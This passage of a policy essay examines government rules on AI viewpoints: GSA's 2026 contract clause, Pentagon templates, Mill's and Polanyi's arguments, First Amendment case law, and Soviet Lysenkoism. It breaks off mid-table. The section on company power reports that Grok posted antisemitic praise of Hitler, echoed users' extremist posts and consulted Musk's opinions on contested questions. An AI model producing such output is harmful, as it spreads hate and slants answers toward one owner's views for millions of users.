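The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was in some ways stricter than the order. It covered AI systems in general and required contractors to use only American ones. It named DEI, and it barred contractors from encoding partisan or ideological judgments but omitted the order's exception for judgments that a user requests or can see. But contractors only had to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles.

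GSA also reserved the right to test a system at any time with its own questions, for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chose. It did not have to reveal the questions or the methods. Secrecy helps because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass them without making it more neutral elsewhere. But a vendor that failed might not learn why. Like the Chinese company that had to guess what its regulator wanted, it would have a reason to restrict its model too much.

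Companies asked for more time to comment. The GSA moved the deadline from 20 March to 3 April and dropped its plan to put the clause into the next update of its contracts (*GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, 2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of firms that sell to the government, warned that needless burdens would drive companies out of the market and leave the government "less, not more, secure".

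The March draft also included a licence for the government to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". Anthropic and the Pentagon had a separate dispute over limits on use, but it did not concern the viewpoint of the models' outputs.

### The June draft and the objections to it

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. The draft removed the reference to DEI and the requirement to use only American systems, and narrowed the licence to the work described in each contract. But it expanded the ban on ideological judgments. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes the revised ban, under which contractors could not intentionally "introduce or embed" such judgments through "training data selection, fine-tuning", retrieval, system prompts or other methods.

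The clause reached furthest beyond the government's own purchases where it applied to training data. A separate system prompt for federal users costs almost nothing, but new training data changes the model for every customer unless the company pays to train a second one. Every developer also has to select training data, and each choice of newspapers, textbooks or legal opinions affects what the model treats as ordinary. The word "intentionally" protected a company that had no partisan aim, but a dispute about the clause could easily have become a dispute about the company's motives.

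GSA received more than 75 comments, and many of the objections were about holding contractors responsible for models they had not made. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does. Palantir also argued that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule, and urged it to withdraw the clause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that contractors that did not make the models "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

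Nvidia raised the opposite problem. The June draft required contractors to pass many of its duties on to the developers of the models they used, a practice contract lawyers call *flowdown*. The publisher of an open-weight model may have no relationship with the government and never see its data. Nvidia argued that such a publisher could not fulfil the duties, so the clause would exclude its models from federal work. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed several of the June changes but also called the flowdown duties unworkable for these developers.

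These companies had commercial reasons to want a weaker clause, but their point about control is sound. A reseller can change a system prompt or add a filter, but it usually cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. M-26-04 had already told agencies to expect less information from vendors further from the developer. The objection is much weaker when the contractor is the developer, which chooses the data and the fine-tuning.

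Civil liberties groups objected to the "unbiased AI principles" themselves, which were a key concern in a joint letter from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and two other organisations.

### The clause that took effect in October

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a *class deviation*, a departure from its normal regulations that it can use before finishing a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it at once, and it took effect on 19 October 2026. Will set several of its terms beside those of June:

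| Subject | June 2026 draft | October 2026 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological judgments | Contractor must not intentionally embed them | Ban removed |
| Factual answers | Model must prioritise accuracy and objectivity | Contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make it do so |
| Suspension | Until the vendor satisfactorily addresses performance issues | At any time |
| Choosing other companies | "Due diligence" over developers, operators, integrators and service providers | "Best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors |
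| Flowdown | Depends on a company's role | Only to subcontractors that handle government data |

The change to the requirement for factual answers benefits knowledge as well as vendors. Every language model sometimes gets facts wrong, so a contractor can't honestly promise that its model will always be truthful. It can promise to design, train and test the model for accuracy, and an agency can check whether it did. The contractor must still make the model acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, so the clause gives it no reason to make the model sound more certain than the evidence allows.

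The government nevertheless kept the March draft's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause no longer forbids a contractor to embed ideological judgments, but an agency can look for them and stop using the model if it dislikes what it finds. GSA removed the list of "unbiased AI principles" from the clause, but the agency can still ask for documents and test methods connected with them, as Will (2026) points out in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

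Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Will that testing models for bias is reasonable but that nobody can be sure what "unsolicited ideological content" means. The word "unsolicited" at least excludes partisan answers that an official requested, such as arguments against immigration controls. Ordinary requests for facts are harder to classify. If an official asks about the causes of a heatwave and the model mentions greenhouse gases, whoever designed the test decides whether that is science or unsolicited ideology.

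The power to suspend a model matters more when a contractor has more money at stake. Customers can usually stop using a product they dislike, and suspending a model is much milder than banning it from the market. But a contractor that loses a large order may still decide that adjusting the model is cheaper than arguing. If the government terminates an order for cause, GSA now caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25 percent of that order. The March draft had made contractors liable for all "reasonable" costs.

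Contractors are now exempt from passing down the rules on foreign control when they use a *fully open* model, one whose developer publishes its architecture, weights, code and data. The exemption does not cover models whose developers publish only the weights. This distinction makes sense for a buyer worried about hidden ideology, because outsiders can inspect the training data of a fully open model. With only the weights, they have to infer from the model's behaviour what the developer included or left out.

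According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause covers chatbots, agents and document tools in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It doesn't cover a contractor's purely internal use of AI. The clause overrides the vendor's standard terms of service where the two conflict.

Reactions were mostly favourable. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah", and told Will that the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement had been. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought the new version would do much less harm, but still worried that an administration with a political agenda could interpret "accuracy" and "objectivity" broadly and pressure a vendor.

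### The Pentagon's guidance and the position at the end of 2026

GSA could soften its own clause but could not change Trump's order. An agency that buys through a GSA contract still has to follow the order's principles and M-26-04, and may add its own terms.

The Defense Department took a more direct approach. On 20 October, the day after GSA's clause took effect, John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, sent acquisition officials a memo with templates to "document, solicit, and enforce" the Unbiased AI Principles. Tenaglia wrote that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but that officials can adapt the wording to the context and risk of each purchase. Harper describes three templates. The office that needs the AI uses the first to choose which disclosures to require, the second lists the documents vendors must submit, and the third contains contract language.

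A developer that sells the same model through GSA and to the Pentagon may therefore have to make reasonable efforts at accuracy under one contract and follow the full neutrality principle under the other. If it doesn't want to maintain two versions, it will probably build for the stricter contract. This is hard to predict because Pentagon officials have the flexibility to ask one vendor for little more than the standard documents and another for detailed tests of bias. National security systems remain exempt from M-26-04, so its requirements apply more fully to the department's office and administrative tools than to its most sensitive systems.

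GSA planned to add its clause to its main government-wide contracts on 6 November. In late November, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still described the clause as a deviation, with formal rulemaking to come. During that rulemaking, GSA will take another round of public comment and could define "unsolicited ideological content" or restore the ban on embedding ideological judgments.

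## The case against any government rule on viewpoint

Better drafting could fix many of the faults in the Chinese and American rules, but a more general objection would remain. The objection is that no government should decide which viewpoints an AI system may express, because people then lose a means of discovering that the government is wrong. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill and the Hungarian-British chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the classic versions of this argument, which concern people, not machines.

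### Mill's argument from fallibility

Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that people lose something when an authority silences an opinion, whether the opinion is true or false. If it is true, they lose the chance to correct a mistake. The authority's certainty that the opinion is false doesn't remove this risk, because people in every age have been sure of things that later generations found absurd. Very often the opinion is mistaken but contains some truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if the opinion is entirely false, people who never hear the accepted view challenged come to hold it as a prejudice. They forget the reasons for it and eventually what it means.

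Mill argues that we are justified in acting on a belief when everyone has had the opportunity to refute it and nobody has. This answers the obvious objection that governments already set taxes and go to war on uncertain judgements, and so may also ban opinions they sincerely believe to be dangerous. A government that forbids people to try to refute its beliefs can't appeal to Mill's justification. People can still show that a tax is bad, for example, unless the government bans criticism of it.

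This answer depends on Mill's claim that human judgement deserves trust only because people can correct their errors. He thinks they need discussion as well as experience to do this, because discussion helps them work out what their experience means.

Mill also anticipated Tang Aijun's argument from social stability. People in Mill's time defended certain beliefs as indispensable to society, whether or not they were true. Mill replied that the usefulness of a belief is itself a matter of opinion, so a government that silences dissent on these grounds still assumes it is infallible, but about the belief's usefulness rather than its truth. If officials say that faith in the Party keeps China stable, the only way to find out whether they are right is to let people argue that it doesn't.

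An elected government has no more right to suppress opinions than an unelected one. Mill thought suppression was at least as harmful when the public supported it as when the public opposed it, and he denied that the people had any right to do it "either by themselves or by their government".

A different passage in Mill applies to neutrality rules. Mill counts suppressing facts and misrepresenting the other side among the gravest offences in debate, but thinks the law can't police them because people commit them constantly in good faith. The GSA's June ban on intentional ideological judgments would have faced this problem because it depended on intent. AI models are somewhat easier to police than people, since an agency can ask a model the same question a thousand times and ignore the developer's motives, but someone in the agency still has to decide which of the missing facts mattered.

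### What changes when the speaker is a machine

Mill writes that the peculiar evil of silencing an opinion is "robbing the human race", and that those who reject the opinion lose even more than those who hold it. Much of his argument therefore still applies to a rule on a language model's answers, even though the model has no convictions and the rule does not silence a believer.

The premise that governments are fallible also applies to AI speech, because it is about the censor, not the speaker. The other premises apply too if we base them on the listener's interest. A model's answer can contain a neglected part of the truth even if nobody believes all of it, and a reader can understand an accepted view better after reading a machine's objection to it.

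Mill wanted people to hear an opinion from someone who actually holds it and will defend it in earnest. A chatbot can set out the case for an unpopular religion, but it may abandon that case as soon as the user pushes back. A rule on chatbots leaves people free to express the same opinion elsewhere, unless the state restricts those places too. The loss is therefore much greater in China, where similar restrictions cover the press and social networks, than in a country where users can find the missing argument in a library or a newspaper. How much is lost in such a country still depends on whether people look for the argument.

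Mill's method of correction also depends on people arguing where their opponents can hear them. A chatbot answers each user in private, so a critic who could expose a mistake may never see it. This is a reason to distrust official framing in chatbots, but it is equally a reason to distrust a slant the developer chose.

### Polanyi's argument from scattered knowledge

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, explains why science makes progress without anyone in charge. He compares scientists to a group trying to finish a huge jigsaw puzzle quickly. If each person takes a share of the pieces and works alone, few will fit together. If each gets a full set but still works alone, the group does little better than its best member. The group works fastest when everyone can see the same puzzle, because each piece one person fits shows the others what they can do next. Scientists cooperate like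 this by publishing their results.

The argument against central control has two more premises. The first is that nobody knows in advance what the finished puzzle will look like, so the work can only go forward one step at a time. The second is that whoever knows a part of the puzzle best is the best person to choose the next step there. A central authority that directs everyone replaces this scattered knowledge with its own.

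Polanyi gives an example of how hard it is to foresee the uses of a scientific theory. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were on a BBC panel that was asked for a technical use of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi also describes an attempt by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to list subjects that universities were neglecting. Its committees spent a year on the project, which seems to have had almost no effect.

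The BBC story is good evidence that experts can't predict where research will lead. The Royal Society story is weaker evidence, since it concerns one list of recommendations that universities were free to ignore. Polanyi concludes that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill", but he sets aside the large amount of research done in government and industrial laboratories. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings seriously but thinks his main conclusions need a more moderate form. The case against viewpoint rules needs only a moderate claim, which is that if an authority fixes an answer in advance, people who find evidence that doesn't fit it have a harder time showing that evidence to anyone else.

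Polanyi did not want every opinion to get equal treatment. Journals have to reject cranks, and scientists ignore many results simply because they are implausible. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh published experiments on hydrogen atoms that would have overturned a good deal of physics. Physicists could find nothing wrong with the experiments but didn't believe them, and Polanyi thought they missed nothing by dismissing them. This authority is acceptable because scientists exercise it over each other, each judging work close to their own, and because they give the highest honours to people who successfully overturn accepted views.

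Polanyi's objection applies to an official who dictates what a model says about vaccines, but not to a developer who trains it to follow medical opinion, even though that opinion may be wrong. A neutrality rule that required equal space for both sides of a question on which scientists mostly agree would also override their judgement. Mill worries most about closing a question, while Polanyi worries most about who has the authority to treat it as closed.

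An AI model can affect what Polanyi's scientists see, although it isn't one of them. If they all had to view the jigsaw through the same screen, whoever controlled the screen could hide a piece from everyone. This is an argument against letting a government control what models show, and also against having only one model.

### Whether American law protects a chatbot's answers

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. A law that singles out a viewpoint normally has to pass *strict scrutiny*, which means the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Very few such laws survive. But in mid-2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* found that courts had given no definitive guidance on whether a chatbot's answers count as speech.

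In the best-known case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the company to rely on its users' First Amendment rights, but was "not prepared" at that early stage to hold that a language model's output is speech. Lyons (2026) says in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the court "punted". The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question. *The Listener's First Amendment* contrasts *Garcia* with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a suit over false statements by ChatGPT, in which a Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law as though the output were a publisher's speech.

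*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) gives two arguments. One is that listeners have a right to receive information even if the speaker has no rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to return a card before the Post Office would deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of Lamont, who wanted a magazine from Beijing, so its decision didn't depend on whether a Chinese publisher had rights in America. Much the same reasoning applies to the output of a machine that has no rights.

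Barthold also argues that developers make editorial choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and decide what it should refuse. This argument relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how social networks could remove or rank posts. The Court sent both cases back for more analysis, but most justices agreed that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own standards. They also rejected Texas's aim of correcting the balance of opinion on private platforms.

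*Moody* supports developers only in part. The majority left open the case of a feed that only gives users what their past behaviour suggests they want. Justice Barrett, in a separate opinion, doubted that a company is expressing anything when it lets an AI tool decide what counts as hateful. No employee chooses the sentences a chatbot writes, so the editorial argument for protecting any single sentence is fairly weak. The argument is much stronger for protecting the principles and instructions that the developer writes to shape all of the model's answers, which are what an ideological mandate tries to change.

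The free-speech group FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) in *Garcia* warned that without free-speech protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over the information AI systems provide. EFF pointed out that the government could then ban chatbots that criticise it. Both groups are advocates, but the conclusion follows if courts treat an answer like any other product feature, since they rarely strike down product regulation.

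Courts can protect chatbots from viewpoint rules without giving them general immunity, just as newspapers have very strong protection against censorship and still pay damages for defamation. Supporters of such rules worry that free speech will become an excuse for any harm a chatbot does. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and objects to OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

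Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, has taken the editorial argument furthest. In April 2026 it sued to stop Colorado's AI Act, which was due to take effect that June. The state described the Act as a ban on algorithmic discrimination, but xAI called it an effort to embed the state's "preferred views" in AI systems, according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026). JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI considers building a model an "expressive act" and the Act a demand to change its training data and system prompts. xAI's description fits a rule on what a chatbot tells people about race better than a rule on whether software rejects someone's loan application. The Justice Department joined the case, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Trump administration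 was thus opposing a state's influence over how developers build their models while the GSA was drafting a contract clause on the same subject.

### Why a condition in a contract is harder to challenge

If Congress banned chatbots from defending affirmative action, any developer could sue, and the ban would probably have to survive strict scrutiny once a court accepted that the answers were speech. A challenger has a much harder case when an agency merely declines to buy a chatbot that offers such opinions unprompted.

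The government may choose what it says and what it pays others to say. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that stopped family-planning clinics from counselling patients about abortion in a federally funded programme. The clinics could still do so with other money, in a separate project. The case for government control is even stronger for an agency's own chatbot, because its output is the government's own speech.

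But the government may not use its money to control speech outside the programme it funds. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (*AOSI*, 2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that required groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution if they took government money to fight HIV. The Court struck the law down as applied to American groups, because an organisation that professes a belief to get a grant can't then drop that belief when it spends its own money.

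An AI contract can contain terms that resemble either case. An agency that writes a system prompt for its own copy of a model is close to *Rust*, while one that required the company to publicly renounce DEI would be close to *AOSI*. A condition on training data is harder to classify, because it also affects private customers unless the company trains a second model, much as the clinics in *Rust* could set up a separate project. Which precedent a court applies may therefore depend on how much a second model would cost. The GSA's June draft, which covered training data, was more open to an objection under *AOSI* than the October clause.

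Contractors also face practical obstacles to suing. An agency can reject a bid for many reasons, and the company has to prove that viewpoint was the real one. A company that wants future contracts has good reason not to sue over a rejected bid.

Courts also judge the government more leniently when it acts as a buyer. If a contractor loses work because of something it said, courts usually weigh the contractor's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its operations well, instead of applying strict scrutiny. Two 2026 rulings on Anthropic show how much this can matter. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and told military contractors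 to stop doing business with it.

On 27 August, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The judge found that the government had exceeded its powers as a buyer by permanently barring the company from every agency and trying to cut off its private business with contractors. The government would have lost even under the more lenient test. But the judge also wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose any AI vendor.

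A month later, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold a separate Pentagon exclusion under a different statute. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because it supported more regulation of AI. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Morse thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

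Neither ruling decides whether a model's answers are speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing to allow a customer certain uses of a product is not itself speech, even when the company has principled reasons. A viewpoint condition is different because it concerns the words the product writes. But a developer challenging one would still face the question that divided these judges, whether the government was punishing a company or just choosing a product. Trump and Hegseth made it unusually easy to argue punishment by attacking Anthropic's ideology in public. An official who simply recorded a low score for neutrality would leave much less evidence of punishment.

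### Pressure without a rule

Officials can also pressure companies privately, without using a law or a contract. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) limits this. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, had hinted to insurers that she would go easier on their unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun-rights groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a view and try to persuade people to reject it, but they may not threaten to use their legal powers to suppress it.

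Andrew Bailey's letter to four AI companies about their rankings of presidents could plausibly be challenged under *Vullo*, since Bailey had the power to take them to court under consumer law, but such a challenge would be difficult to bring. The insurers in *Vullo* had little reason to fight for the NRA, but the NRA knew it had lost their business and could sue. When a company softens a chatbot's answers, no one is in the NRA's position. Users might claim that they have lost information, but in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled that social media users lacked standing because they couldn't show that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the moderation they complained of. Chatbot users would face the same problem, and would struggle even to show that an answer had changed.

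### The power of the companies

Without government rules, developers still have to choose the values that guide their models' behavior, and a few companies now do this for systems that more than a billion people use. Nobody elected these companies, and a user who thinks an answer is slanted has nowhere to appeal. This is the strongest objection to the case against government rules, and Mill's own premises support it. AI executives are as fallible as ministers, and an opinion that disappears from their models may be as true as one that a government suppresses.

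Grok's behaviour in July 2025 is a good example. Musk had complained that Grok was too deferential to mainstream media, and early that month he announced that xAI had improved it. The published system prompt now included instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on Musk's social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, stopped Grok's written replies for a time and removed the line about political incorrectness. On 12 July it apologised, blaming a change in other code that had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts for 16 hours. Around the same time, people testing the new Grok 4 found that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions.

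One person's preferences could therefore affect what a widely used system told the public, without a vote or warning. Defenders of a free market in AI respond mainly by pointing to competition, disclosure and user choice.

Competition worked in one respect, because other companies' chatbots didn't start praising Hitler and people could see that something had gone wrong with Grok. Suppose four developers each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly suppressing some true claim. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four suppress it is 0.2 to the fourth power, or 1 in 625. A government that is no wiser than the developers, but can bind them all, has a 1 in 5 chance of removing the claim everywhere. The advantage of having several developers shrinks as they become more alike. If they train on the same text, copy each other's methods and distil each other's models, they will tend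 to make the same mistakes, and four companies may offer little more protection than one.

Competition is also poor at punishing errors. Customers leave only if they notice a problem and care about it, which is likely with praise for Hitler and unlikely with a subtle slant on tax policy. Even Grok's praise for Hitler did not deter the Pentagon, which announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million on 14 July, six days after the posts. Nine days later, Trump signed the order on "woke AI", which didn't include Grok among its examples. A government with its own political preferences may be no better than the market at correcting a private company's slant.

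Disclosure worked better, but not well enough. xAI had begun publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Outsiders could therefore read the line about political incorrectness and suspect it at once. But xAI later traced the failure mainly to instructions it had not published. Stronger disclosure would need a law, and xAI is challenging one. According to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, the company sued California over a requirement to publish a high-level summary of training data, partly on the ground that the requirement violates the First Amendment. Such a law makes a company say something, but it does not regulate the model's answers, so it is far easier to reconcile with Mill than a rule on viewpoint.

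Letting users set a chatbot's outlook themselves would address the complaint that one executive decides for everyone, at least on matters of taste and political values. It wouldn't help someone who wants to know whether a claim is true, and it could make Mill's problem worse, because people who choose a chatbot that agrees with them may hear fewer objections. According to xAI, the Grok failure came partly from giving users too much of what they seemed to want. Grok was also replying in public threads, so many people who read its posts had never chosen to use it.

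Private power over what AI says remains a real problem, but it isn't a good reason for a government to choose the viewpoints itself. That would replace several unaccountable companies with a single unaccountable authority that can also punish its critics. Better remedies make it harder for any one organization to control what people learn. Governments can block mergers that would leave only one or two large developers, require companies to publish the instructions they give their models, and let outsiders test those models. If competition failed anyway and one company supplied nearly everyone's answers, the case for regulating it would be much stronger, but giving rivals a right to reach its users would still be safer than an official list of acceptable opinions.

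## Soviet biology under Lysenko

Critics of government control over what AI may say often cite the fate of Soviet biology. In August 1948, the Soviet government made Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity compulsory and suppressed genetics, the mainstream science of heredity abroad. Genetics did not fully return until 1964–65. Lysenko was an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family. His theory was wrong, but officials promoted it because he promised more grain sooner than anyone else, not because they wanted to spread a falsehood.

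### What Lysenko claimed and how geneticists answered

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn because it needs a period of cold to flower, but a hard winter can kill the young plants. In the late 1920s Lysenko proposed chilling the seed and sowing it in spring instead, a technique that became known as *vernalization*. The effect on flowering is real, and plant physiologists still use the word. But *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) explains that researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had studied the technique before Lysenko and had not seen it raise yields.

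Lysenko also claimed that chilling changed the plant's heredity, so that a winter variety could become a spring variety and pass the change on to its offspring. This was the *inheritance of acquired traits*, an old idea that most geneticists had abandoned. Lysenko expanded it into a general theory with the help of Isaak Prezent, a Marxist philosopher. He called it "Michurinist biology" after Ivan Michurin, a celebrated fruit breeder who died in 1935 and whose main ideas had little to do with it. Lysenko denied that genes exist. He thought every part of an organism carried heredity, and that a breeder could "retrain" a plant by changing its growing conditions.

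Geneticists answered that organisms inherit genes, which lie on the chromosomes. Cold can change how a plant grows without changing the genes it passes on. Genes do mutate, but not in whatever direction the environment requires, so a breeder has to cross varieties, raise many offspring and select the best. Geneticists promised new varieties in four or five years, while Lysenko promised them in two or three.

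The two sides also disagreed about chance. Suppose a tomato plant carries one gene for red fruit and one for yellow, and red masks yellow. If the plant fertilises itself, an offspring has yellow fruit only if it inherits two yellow genes, which has a chance of ½ × ½, or ¼. A geneticist can't predict the colour of any one seedling's fruit, but can predict that about 250 out of 1,000 seedlings will have yellow fruit. Lysenko thought this was not science. In his closing speech to the agricultural academy, translated in *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), he said that "science is the enemy of chance" and mocked geneticists for reducing biology to statistics. By rejecting statistics, he also gave up the usual way to tell whether a good harvest came from a technique or from luck.

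Lysenko's main exhibit in that speech was a set of grafted tomatoes. He had grafted a variety with cut leaves and yellow fruit onto a variety with potato-like leaves and red fruit, then sown seeds from the lower plant. Most of the offspring looked like the lower plant, but six had cut leaves, and several of these also had yellow fruit. Lysenko argued that since chromosomes do not pass through a graft, heredity must travel in the sap. The botanist Petr Zhukovskii suspected that pollen from one variety had reached the other. Lysenko replied that such a cross would produce cut leaves with red fruit, not yellow.

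Lysenko was right about the cross, but plants with cut leaves and yellow fruit look just like the variety he had grafted on top, so a few stray seeds would explain them. A fair test would have required covering the flowers to keep out stray pollen, growing ungrafted plants of both varieties alongside, and counting the unusual offspring in each group. He described no such comparison and did not say how many plants he had grown.

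### How vernalization became policy

Stalin began forcing peasants onto collective farms in the late 1920s, and the state seized much of their grain. The resulting crisis made officials impatient for good news. Ukraine's commissar for agriculture, Aleksandr Shlikhter, took up vernalization as a miracle technique. In November 1929 several leading plant scientists called it promising but advised testing it thoroughly before farms used it widely. The government ignored them and ordered farms to start using it in 1931.

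By 1935 vernalization had proved far too laborious, and sometimes harmful, because fewer of the treated seeds germinated. This did little damage to Lysenko, who blamed enemies for his failures and made new promises. Kojevnikov (1995), reviewing Valery Soyfer's *Lysenko and the Tragedy of Soviet Science*, describes how Lysenko would make a radical proposal, take public credit for it, and shift attention to another grand one before anyone could check the last.

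Lysenko's early supporters included good scientists. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant scientist, had collected seeds in about 50 countries and was the first president of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences, which oversaw Soviet agricultural research. He considered vernalization a useful laboratory tool because breeders could use it to make plants from different parts of the world flower at the same time and then cross them. Vavilov praised Lysenko's work at an international congress in 1932. After the famine of 1932 and 1933, the Soviet commissar for agriculture told him to give Lysenko full assistance, and he did. According to the historian Roll-Hansen's *A lesson from Lysenkoism?* (2010), Vavilov was still vigorously defending Lysenko in scientific debates in the summer of 1935.

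Each promotion made Lysenko harder to contradict. He gained his own journal in 1932, became director of a research institute in Odessa in 1936, and became president of the agricultural academy in 1938. He could then give his allies jobs throughout the system that was supposed to evaluate his methods.

### From debate to arrest

Geneticists opposed Lysenko in two public debates, each about a week long (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017, *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*). At the first, in December 1936, leading geneticists criticised Lysenko's experiments in detail, while his side called genetics foreign, racist and useless to farmers. The geneticists gained research money but lost credibility with officials. Party philosophers judged the second debate, in October 1939, and their opinion now counted for more than experimental results. They rebuked Lysenko for using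 his administrative power against opponents, but agreed with him that genetics was impractical and contrary to Darwin.

Between the two debates, criticism became dangerous. In April 1937 Lysenko complained that the academy's leaders gave his work too little support. Soon afterwards the state shot the academy's president, Aleksandr Muralov, and two of his deputies. Lysenko also publicly accused geneticists of obstructing his work at the height of Stalin's purge, when such an accusation could be fatal. The purge killed many people who had nothing to do with genetics, however, so not every death can be attributed to him.

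In June 1939 Prezent and Lysenko complained to the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov was making it look as though the Soviet Union persecuted science. Borinskaya and colleagues say this complaint prompted his arrest. The police arrested Vavilov in August 1940, a court sentenced him to death in July 1941, and he starved to death in custody in January 1943, according to Memorial University's *History of Soviet Genetics*. Lysenko took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics.

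Even then, universities still taught genetics and biologists still criticised Lysenko in public. After the war the geneticists nearly recovered their position. In 1945 the plant geneticist Anton Zhebrak lobbied Party officials and asked British and American colleagues to criticise Lysenko in print, because the government then cared about Western scientific opinion. These colleagues produced a translation of one of Lysenko's books, a long critical study and more than a dozen reviews and articles. The campaign impressed Soviet officials until 1947, when the Cold War made Western support a liability.

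### The session of August 1948

In late 1946 Stalin gave Lysenko 200 grams of seed from a branching wheat. Lysenko promised a harvest of 15,000 kilograms per hectare from it, about 20 times the 700 to 800 that Soviet wheat fields usually produced. He knew that earlier attempts to farm branching wheat had failed. In October 1947 he wrote to Stalin about this work and asked for official support against the geneticists. Stalin replied within days that Michurin's approach to biology was the only scientific one.

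This exchange was private. The following spring, Yuri Zhdanov, head of the Party's science section, criticised Lysenko in a speech to officials. Lysenko complained to Stalin and offered to resign. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*, Zhdanov then had to write a letter of repentance.

The academy met from 31 July to 7 August 1948 with about 700 people present. Stalin had edited Lysenko's opening address himself. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics, and most of the others praised Lysenko. Among the eight, the geneticist Joseph Rapoport predicted that biologists would soon understand what genes are made of, and the physiologist Boris Zavadovskii pointed out that farmers had sown millions of hectares with varieties bred by geneticists.

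Lysenko ended the debate by announcing that the Party's Central Committee "has examined my report and approved it". Disagreeing with him about biology now meant disagreeing with the Party. Three of his eight opponents recanted at once, and others followed. Rapoport refused, and the Party expelled him.

On 23 August 1948 the minister of higher education ordered the dismissal of everyone who had actively fought Michurinist biology. Three days later, in the decree *Michurinist Biology* (1948), the USSR Academy of Sciences closed three laboratories, including that of the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin. It ordered institutes to remove supporters of genetics from scientific councils and journal boards, and to revise their research plans for 1948 to 1950. It also required publishing plans and the training of young researchers to serve the new doctrine. In a resolution the same day, *Party Control of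 Science-Genetics* (1948), the Academy's leaders confessed that they had supported "formal-genetic pseudo-science".

Officials also withdrew and destroyed several biology textbooks, and laboratories lost their mutant strains, the living stocks that genetics experiments depend on. Researchers would need years to rebuild a collection of strains, much longer than a later government would need to reprint a book.

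### How many people and how many years

Most of the available figures come from Borinskaya and colleagues, who draw on Russian archives and earlier histories:

| Group | Number | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|
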